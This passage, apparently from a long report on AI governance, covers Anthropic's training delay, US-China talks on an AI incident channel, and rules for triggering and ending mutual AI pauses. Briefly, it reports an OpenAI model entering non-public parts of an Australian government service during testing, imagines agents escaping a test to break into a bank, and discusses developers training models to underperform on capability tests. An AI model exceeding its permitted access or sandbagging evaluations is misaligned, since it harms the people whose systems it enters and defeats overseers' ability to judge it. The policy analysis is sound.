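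On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The declaration appeared in a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing, and Zinner found no separate announcement. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. Acting on expectations helps when a danger shows up late in the data, but outsiders could not check Anthropic's judgement because it had withheld its forecasts for future models.

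Amodei announced a delay on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 additional staff from building models to safety and security work.

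Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. METR's latest estimate is that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 9% in 14 days and by 46% to 77% in 60 to 90 days, so the shorter wait is mostly useful as practice.

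Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the news, so investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company. They might react differently to a delay with no end date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### What governments could copy

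Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards when they could no longer rule out a danger, before they had proof that it existed. Two governments could adopt the same rule for modest measures, such as extra testing or tighter security around a model, but would find it much harder to accept for a halt in training. A government that had to halt training whenever it could not prove a model safe might have to do so almost permanently, since both companies and their reviewers find it increasingly difficult to provide that proof.

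Governments could also use outside reviewers, as Anthropic did. METR could correct Anthropic's account because the company let it see confidential material and publish its disagreement. But METR is American, and Anthropic had no reason to fear that it would pass secrets to a competitor. The US government would be very unlikely to let a Chinese reviewer read the same files.

The companies had an easier task than rival states would. Each was judging a model it had built and could test as often as it liked, and a mistaken pause would set it back weeks against competitors in the same country. A government responding to a rival's declaration would have to stop its own companies because of a model it had never seen. It would also worry that the rival had not stopped. Anthropic wrote in a post quoted by Quartz (2026) that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

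This uncertainty matters even inside one country. Anthropic promises to delay if it has strong evidence that its competitors are being careful, but it admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell. American companies at least share a government that could inspect them all and impose the same delay on each, whereas nobody has that authority over both the United States and China.

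## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They had also said that people should stay in control of some military decisions. Neither had promised to slow anything down. The evidence is mostly short statements that the two governments wrote separately, and these differ on several points.

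### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese delegation complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Sun (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the meeting a "cautious but meaningful step" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* and thinks it made AI a standing item in official talks. But the next formal dialogue took more than two years to arrange, as Sun's Tsinghua colleague Xiao Qian (2026) pointed out in *Foreign Policy*.

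On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement is still the clearest limit the two countries have agreed on, because letting a machine make the decision is obviously different from leaving it to a human.

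It was also an easy promise to make. American policy already required a human decision, and nothing suggests that China planned to let a machine decide. The promise does not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to see how much its officers rely on such software.

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a wider aim, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and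 what they left unresolved* saw only uncertain promise in the new channels for talks.

### The September texts

On 20 September, after weekend talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revealed to reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

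Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two governments had already held their first AI dialogue during those trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, though the governments had held AI talks before.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of 25 September, and the Chinese account followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

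| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | Communication about "SI incidents" | Communication about "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government did not use it in its own text, and Xi and his foreign minister still say "AI". The difference is probably harmless while both governments mean the same thing. But most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so the difference could cause trouble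 if the governments had to decide whether the channel covered an attack with a cheap, mediocre model.

Neither government limited the channel to serious incidents or to accidents. The Chinese phrase, which Caixin (2026) used in its headline, uses *shijian*, an ordinary word for any event or incident. It could cover a criminal's deliberate use of AI or a model escaping its developer's control. Xi seems to have had deliberate use in mind when he proposed at the White House that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

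Neither text obliges anyone to send a warning or to answer one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as having ended "without a formal AI agreement". It was written a few hours before the White House published its account, but the description still seems fair, since the two sides then issued parallel statements about things they meant to set up.

The two militaries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable than diplomacy between two leaders alone. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which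 carried his comment, described the Chinese statement as light on details.

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent described the American plans more fully on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted the two sides to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary had listed neither subject.

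If the two governments compared their testing methods, it would help them find a test both trust, which is one of the hardest parts of a mutual-restraint trigger. They would still be far from sharing results. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information and warns that distrust could hinder even those.

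Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC they had discussed superintelligence and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes to mean the definition of "minimum". Undefined guardrails are compatible with almost any position, including the one Trump stated the same day, when he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

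In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xinhua did not mention guardrails or any agreement about military AI.

News of a military understanding came from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions:

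- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are three different rules. Suppose a commander orders an air campaign, and drones then choose their own targets for a week. The drones comply with the third rule because the commander launched the operation, but they break the first because nobody was involved in the later decisions. Whether they break the second depends on whether a single drone strike is a "major" action. "Involved" is weaker than "control", the word the leaders used about nuclear weapons in 2024, because an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is still involved.

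Bessent may have been speaking loosely in a television interview. He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. If Beijing had accepted a rule this important, its own account would probably mention it. Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include military decisions, so the Americans may have understood a Chinese statement of principle as a specific commitment.

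It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for the round. Xinhua's and Reuters' accounts of the summit mention neither a separate meeting of AI officials nor any results from one. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so one or both governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November round.

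### Which parts of a trigger are missing

Arden and Boral, the invented states, needed six things for their agreement. The table sets the two newest real arrangements against the same list.

| Part of the trigger | The incident channel | The understanding on military decisions, as Bessent describes it |
|---|---|---|
| The thing measured | "Incidents", without a definition | Whether a human is involved |
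| The threshold | None in the texts; Bessent says "serious" | "Major", without a definition |
| The observer | Apparently the state whose model is involved | Nobody |
| Who may invoke it | Either government can send a warning, but neither has named an office | Nobody |
| The response | None | None |
| The exit condition | None, as there is no restraint to end | None |

A case from June 2026 shows how much depends on the word "serious". During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. China had no direct stake, but its government might well want to know that an American model had broken into a foreign state's computers during a test. The September texts don't help an American official decide whether to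 tell Beijing about such an incident.

The official would also have to learn of the incident first. Bessent describes a channel through which either government could quickly report an incident involving its own models. But private companies run most of these models, and a company that expected its government to pass its report quickly to Beijing would have another reason to delay it.

It is also unclear whether "its own models" includes models that foreigners run. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so anybody can run them anywhere. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Washington might regard a wave of such attacks as an incident involving Chinese AI. Beijing could answer that the attackers were foreigners using free software, so it had no incident to report.

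Each government apparently judges events for itself, which may be the only rule that either would accept. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between Washington and Moscow worked the same way. But American and Chinese officials have no equivalent of the test in that agreement, which was whether an event could create a risk of nuclear war.

Nobody has said publicly who would staff the line either. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated it alongside tariffs, and the Chinese commerce ministry places the dialogue inside the trade consultations, although the foreign ministry announced the plan in May. Trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention, which China's diplomats and military officers have not always been able to offer their American counterparts, though they may seem an odd choice to receive an urgent warning about runaway software. The greater risk is that a quarrel over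 tariffs would also interrupt the AI talks.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. He fears that one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank. Washington sends a prompt and honest warning. Beijing must decide whether to believe it, since a government that had attacked the bank on purpose would send the same message. Chinese officials would want the agents' logs, but the logs might reveal how the model works and which security flaws it exploited. They would also want to know whether the company had shut the agents down, which the September texts do not require.

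The 1971 agreement is a precedent for that last point, since it obliged the owner of a nuclear weapon involved in an accident to try to make it harmless. A duty to disconnect an escaped AI model would be a modest addition to the AI channel, and most companies would presumably do it anyway. It would fall far short of a mutual-restraint trigger, because only the model's owner would have to stop.

The direct link of 1963 began with no list of events and no duty to send a message, and the first list came eight years later. Washington and Beijing could also add definitions once their channel exists, though it is doubtful that they have eight years to do so. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism set a precedent that other countries might follow.

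### Calls that nobody answered

A channel is also useless if nobody answers, and China and the United States have a poor record on this. In 1998 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 American crew members made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In the first hours after the collision, the American ambassador in Beijing could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls.

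In 2008 the two countries added a telephone line between their defence ministries. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. China had also cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

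Kurt Campbell, who coordinated President Biden's policy on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotlines had rung for hours in empty rooms. One common explanation is that Chinese officers and diplomats cannot speak for their government until its top leaders have settled on a position. Another is that Beijing sees little benefit in making American operations near its coast safer. Chinese analysts have compared crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, and they could raise the same objection to an incident channel that made American companies feel freer to develop AI faster.

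The closest precedent for the AI channel is a 2015 agreement on hacking. That September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets through computer networks, and they set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for problems with cybercrime investigations. In 2017, the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with another, which met that October and then lapsed. The arrangement had decent definitions and named ministers in charge on both sides, but it did not last once the two governments lost interest.

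Not all of these failures apply to AI. In 2001 and 2023, Washington wanted a conversation in which a Chinese official would have to defend a position. A written notice is easier to handle because the receiver only has to read it and pass it on. China has shown that it can send such notices. In September 2024, it gave the United States some advance warning before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the warning.

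But a missile test is planned, and the government that gives notice of it has nothing to be embarrassed about. Beijing's refusals in 2001 and 2023 came when it felt it was the injured party. If American agents broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing would feel that way again, just when Washington most needed it to believe a message.

### A "genuine security threat"

Each government has suspected that the other benefits from warnings about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese leaders and state media had called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to keep America ahead. The tone softened before the September summit, but such suspicions would return as soon as anyone proposed a halt.

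Against this background, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called in a post for a "genuine security threat" to be kept separate from ordinary technological competition. The demand is reasonable for a trigger, because Arden would not stop its training runs if it thought Boral had declared an emergency to catch up. A definition agreed in advance, with a measurable condition, would make that suspicion harder to sustain.

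The two governments disagree, however, about the boundary between competition and security. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. To Beijing this looks like competition presented as security. Bessent regards it as security, and argued after the summit that an American technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On his view, helping American laboratories stay ahead is itself a safety measure, so there is very little competition that CCTV could separate from safety.

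Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, is more hopeful. Writing before the September summit, Xiao argued that dialogue could let the two countries manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep their AI rivalry from causing a crisis, though it cannot end their strategic competition. Xiao called sustained talks a strategic necessity because the risks of frontier models cross borders, and urged both governments to move quickly and with clear goals.

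Xiao cites people who run AI companies as evidence that the two countries are converging on the importance of safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for immediate action on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI had begun to speak publicly about preparing for it. Their statements show that engineers in both countries take the subject seriously, but are weaker evidence about the two governments, which would have to agree on any trigger.

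Beijing has also asked for more than a bilateral deal. On 23 October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which could contain such rules. It would cover human oversight of AI, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham's office said that Britain would pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. If Washington and Beijing both signed, the compact could provide some of the definitions that the incident channel lacks.

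Before then, Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggests that the final tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce have been left for that meeting.

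## How would a trigger be invoked, and how would the restraint end?

Either government can send a warning through the US-China incident channel, but the warning doesn't oblige either government to act. A mutual-restraint trigger also needs a rule for turning a warning into a halt and another for ending the halt. The hard part of both rules is deciding whose consent to require. Nixon and Brezhnev didn't settle that question in 1973, when they promised to consult if a nuclear conflict appeared likely.

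### Four ways to declare a halt

Two governments could let either one declare that a threshold has been crossed, require both to sign the declaration, leave the decision to an independent technical panel, or start the halt automatically when a test gives a certain result. These rules produce different errors even if everyone is honest and uses the same test.

Suppose the invented states Arden and Boral test time horizons against a threshold of 70 hours. As before, a single reading raises a false alarm for about 17% of safe models and misses about 16% of dangerous ones. Under the first two rules in the table, each state takes an independent reading. Under the panel rule, three panel members each take one and decide by majority.

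| Who invokes | False alarms (safe models) | Missed crossings (dangerous models) | An easy way to abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state alone | 31% | 2.5% | A state that is behind calls a halt on weak evidence |
| Both states jointly | 3% | 29% | The state that has the model refuses to sign |
| A panel of three | 8% | 7% | Governments pick or pressure the members |
| Automatic, on one reading | 17% | 16% | A developer trains its model to fail the test |

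If either state can invoke the trigger alone, a safe model avoids a false alarm only when both readings are correct, which happens about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83). If both states must sign, one mistaken reading is enough to let a dangerous model through. The panel does better than the automatic rule only because it takes three readings, and it would lose most of that advantage if a flaw in the tasks distorted all three in the same way.

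Self-interest would make these biases worse. If either state can call a halt alone, the two could discourage opportunistic calls by limiting their number or keeping each halt short. If both must sign, the state with the dangerous model could demand an unrelated concession, such as a tariff cut, in return for its signature.

A panel's bias depends on its members and on how much evidence they demand. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 scheme for AI companies, includes a version in which one auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes giving outside assessors the same access as employees. The assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap that risk, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

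The AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy scenarios, calls this cap "enormously high". It also concedes that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and that a government could more easily abuse a subjective rating than a plain limit on compute. A panel with equal numbers from two rival states could deadlock. Adding a member from a third country would give that person the deciding vote, and both governments would lobby them.

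When negotiators set the threshold for an automatic rule, they choose whether it will lean towards false alarms or missed triggers, and nobody can overrule a bad reading. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch a developer that trained its model to underperform on tests. The auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks to see if hidden ability emerged, and use AI systems to search the company's research records for signs of cheating.

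The group also suggests a limit that needs no capability test. Companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Checking when a model was trained is much easier than checking what it can do, though a company could still hide a newer model.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed draft of an international halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence until they know how to do it safely. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. The main halt would begin when the agreement took effect,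 so it has no trigger, but the draft uses all four invocation rules for smaller decisions.

The main limits apply automatically:

- The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Arden and Boral's limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that much.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse.
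- Developers may train smaller models without permission.
- Developers may add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the agreement.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They chose low figures because they consider setting a limit too high much worse than setting it too low.

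An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, oversee training and test models. It could pause a training run that showed worrying abilities. Its director could change the compute limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each member of the council could veto the technical body's decisions.

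Under the draft, a state that suspects another of cheating notifies it and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If this does not settle the matter, the council can order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

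This procedure would probably fail in the most important case, a suspected violation by the United States or China. The council needs consensus to order an inspection, so either country could block a visit to its own data centres. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it.

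If the council does not act, Article XII lets any member state act alone. A state with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publicly explain its purpose and what would end it. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action.

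Similar agreements usually leave such threats implicit. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everybody knows what to expect. A written article can also restrict the use of force, for example by banning annexation and regime change. Scher and colleagues argue that states already behave this way, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

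The draft lets the attacking state judge the evidence itself, which is the obvious objection to it. Letting either side act alone creates a bias towards false alarms, and a mistake could mean bombing a data centre where nothing prohibited was happening. A review could not undo the bombing, and if the attacker were the United States or China, that state could presumably block an adverse finding.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents force as an option when other methods are ineffective, but the article itself lets a state skip sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that feared superintelligence could describe almost any case that way. The legal basis is also weak, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed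 attack. Scher and colleagues answer that the speed and scale of the danger may require a state to act first. They also hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling.

Other objections concern the side effects of the whole plan. The draft restricts AI research as well as training, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the compute limits. These restrictions would also slow some AI safety research. Chip tracking and interviews with researchers could help an authoritarian government, though Scher and colleagues think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power far more. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and describe stages that could lead to it, starting with joint declarations and modest exchanges of information.

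### Agreeing now and stopping later

A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed a lighter arrangement, a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would restrict development only if models came too close to posing a global threat, such as loss of control. A network of national AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would judge whether a model was safe, and governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate.

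The main attraction is that governments need not agree on when the danger will arrive. One that expects it in three years and one that expects it in ten could sign the same treaty, and the second would not expect to give anything up for a long time. The proposal includes both a trigger and a panel to invoke it, but the article does not specify how close is too close. The institutes would also need to work quickly. Britain's institute took about three months to confirm publicly that OpenAI's Astra model had reached its highest hacking level.

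Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. If inspectors discover it after training, governments have to control the use of the finished model as well as the training of new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. A conditional treaty would also need its inspectors and chip registers in place before it is triggered. The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to find and consolidate their chips. On METR's latest trend estimate, AI time horizons would more than double in that time.

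The Center for American Progress made more modest proposals for the September 2026 talks. Its five deliverables were the AI red phone, the definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group with a fixed date for its next meeting, a commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The definition would start narrow and could expand later. The working group would examine a Chinese suggestion to test jointly for capabilities that could cause serious harm.

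A trigger needs an agreed definition most of all, and Washington and Beijing do not have one. The Chinese state broadcaster's post contained a second condition, that the United States first prove its rules bind its own companies. Any rule for invoking the trigger would have to meet that demand, because China would be unlikely to accept a halt that American companies could ignore.

### How a halt could end

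Governments may be more willing to start a halt if they know how it will end. Finke compares seven ways to decide when to relax a limit on training compute. He rates them on accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real risk), verifiability, how much freedom they leave each state, and precedent in earlier treaties.

| Way to decide | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
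| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

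Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one example he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none got answers to all ten. When the system's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If two governments had used the first result as an exit condition, they would have lifted their halt too soon.

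The medium rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. As Finke concedes, a lack of incidents while the limits apply does not show that development would be safe without those limits. A state that wanted to prolong the halt could also cause an incident on purpose.

He considers START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent. It had a 15-year term, which the parties could extend by five years, and either could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. New START had a ten-year term, allowed one extension of up to five years, and required three months' notice for withdrawal. The United States and Russia used the extension, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

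Finke borrows the fixed term, the extension and the withdrawal clause. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not accept the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. He worries mainly about a country outside the agreement catching up, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

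If the restraint expires by default and extending it needs every state's consent, one state that wants to resume can end it by refusing. The MIRI draft instead has no end date. Lifting its limits would require both Washington and Beijing to agree, so either could prolong them indefinitely. The suggested conditions for lifting them include a safety field with years of proven success and a globally monitored AI project. A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but must first give up its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable.

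Two governments may not be able to keep extending a halt even if both want to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips. The other country would have less time to detect the cheating and respond, so both would have to spend more on monitoring.

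In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country after 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means the agreement is never worthwhile. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than the exact number of months. All of them are well short of Finke's five years, and of the pause from 2035 to 2040 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence. Freezing the number of chips would remove the cause of the problem in Gan's model, but it would also restrict companies that only wanted to serve more customers.

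### An alarm, from the first hour to the last month

Suppose Arden and Boral return to their first test, in which a model crosses the line if it can improve a small model, without human help, in at least 5 of 10 two-week attempts, but rewrite the rest of their agreement. Either president may now call a 30-day halt. A panel of three, with one member from each state and one from a neutral country, may extend it to six months by majority vote. Both presidents must agree to anything longer. The two states have also adopted the MIRI draft's deadlines for answers and access.

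One day an engineer at a Boral company tells Arden's embassy that an unreleased model has succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts.

| Time since the warning | What should happen | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Arden's president sends a warning that names the company and the score | Arden may wait for days to protect the engineer |
| Hour 36 | Boral acknowledges the warning | The office that receives it may have no authority to answer |
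| Hour 120 (day 5) | Boral supplies the test records and a list of large training runs | The company refuses to reveal secrets, and Boral says that staff helped the model, so the successes do not count |
| Hour 122 | Arden calls the temporary halt, and both states have three days to comply | Arden's own companies object, because they must stop too |
| Day 8 | Both states halt all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | A government may lack the legal power to stop a private company |
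| Day 9 | Inspectors enter the company's site | Boral rejects some of their names, or the company has moved the model |
| Weeks 2 to 4 | Inspectors repeat the test | The two sides dispute which version of the model to test and which tools to give it |
| End of week 4 | Inspectors report 4 successes in 10 | Each state cites the result that suits it |
| Day 38 | The halt ends unless the panel has extended it | The neutral member has the deciding vote, and both states know it |

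The delay at hour 36 could come from ordinary bureaucracy. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the US-China dialogue needs agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. Without such agencies, an endorsement from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Boral's duty officer could forward the warning within minutes and then wait days for three ministries to agree on a reply.

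The legal obstacle on day 8 exists in the United States. *The Law of Stop* (2026) searched forty laws and other instruments for powers to halt AI. It found none in California's Senate Bill 53 or in the White House Accord, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. It lists a halting provision in China's 2023 rules on generative AI.

Washington has improvised before, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recounts. Anthropic also pointed out that people could already reproduce the flaw behind the order in rival systems. Because that order concerned access to finished models, a president who wanted to stop training would need a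 different legal basis, and three days is very little time to find one.

The inspectors' result is less conclusive than it seems. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 4 or lower out of 10 in about 38% of test series, and 7 or higher in about 17%. The company and the inspectors could therefore both be reporting their scores honestly, and their combined result is 11 successes in 20 attempts. A series of 100 attempts would be much more informative, but the inspectors only have enough chips to run ten at a time. The series would take 20 weeks, and the temporary halt ends in ten days.

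If the neutral member votes to lift the halt, both countries' companies resume from their saved weights, so they lose a month but little of the computing they had already done. Arden will have more trouble making its next warning credible, and Boral will search for the engineer.

If the neutral member votes for an extension, the inspectors have time to run the longer series, but the Boral company also has time to find a way for its model to fail the test without becoming less useful. Suppose the model succeeds in 58 of 100 attempts, and the company responds with new safeguards that Arden's experts consider inadequate. Extending the restraint again at the end of the sixth month requires both presidents' signatures. If Boral's president declines to sign, the company can resume training the next day.

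## Why would either side stop when the trigger was invoked?

In the invented alarm, Arden and Boral both shut down their large training runs on day 8. Either could have ignored the notice, or stopped some runs and hidden others. Inspections make hiding runs harder, but each president must first decide whether to comply at all, and the best choice depends heavily on what the other is likely to do.

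### When stopping pays

Game theorists, who study such decisions mathematically, label the four possible outcomes with letters. Each letter in the table stands for how good that outcome is for Arden.

| | Boral stops | Boral continues |
|---|---|---|
| Arden stops | R | S |
| Arden continues | T | P |

Suppose R is 10, T is 8, P is 4 and S is 0. Arden would most like both states to stop. It would least like to stop alone, because it would fall behind and still have to live with whatever Boral built.

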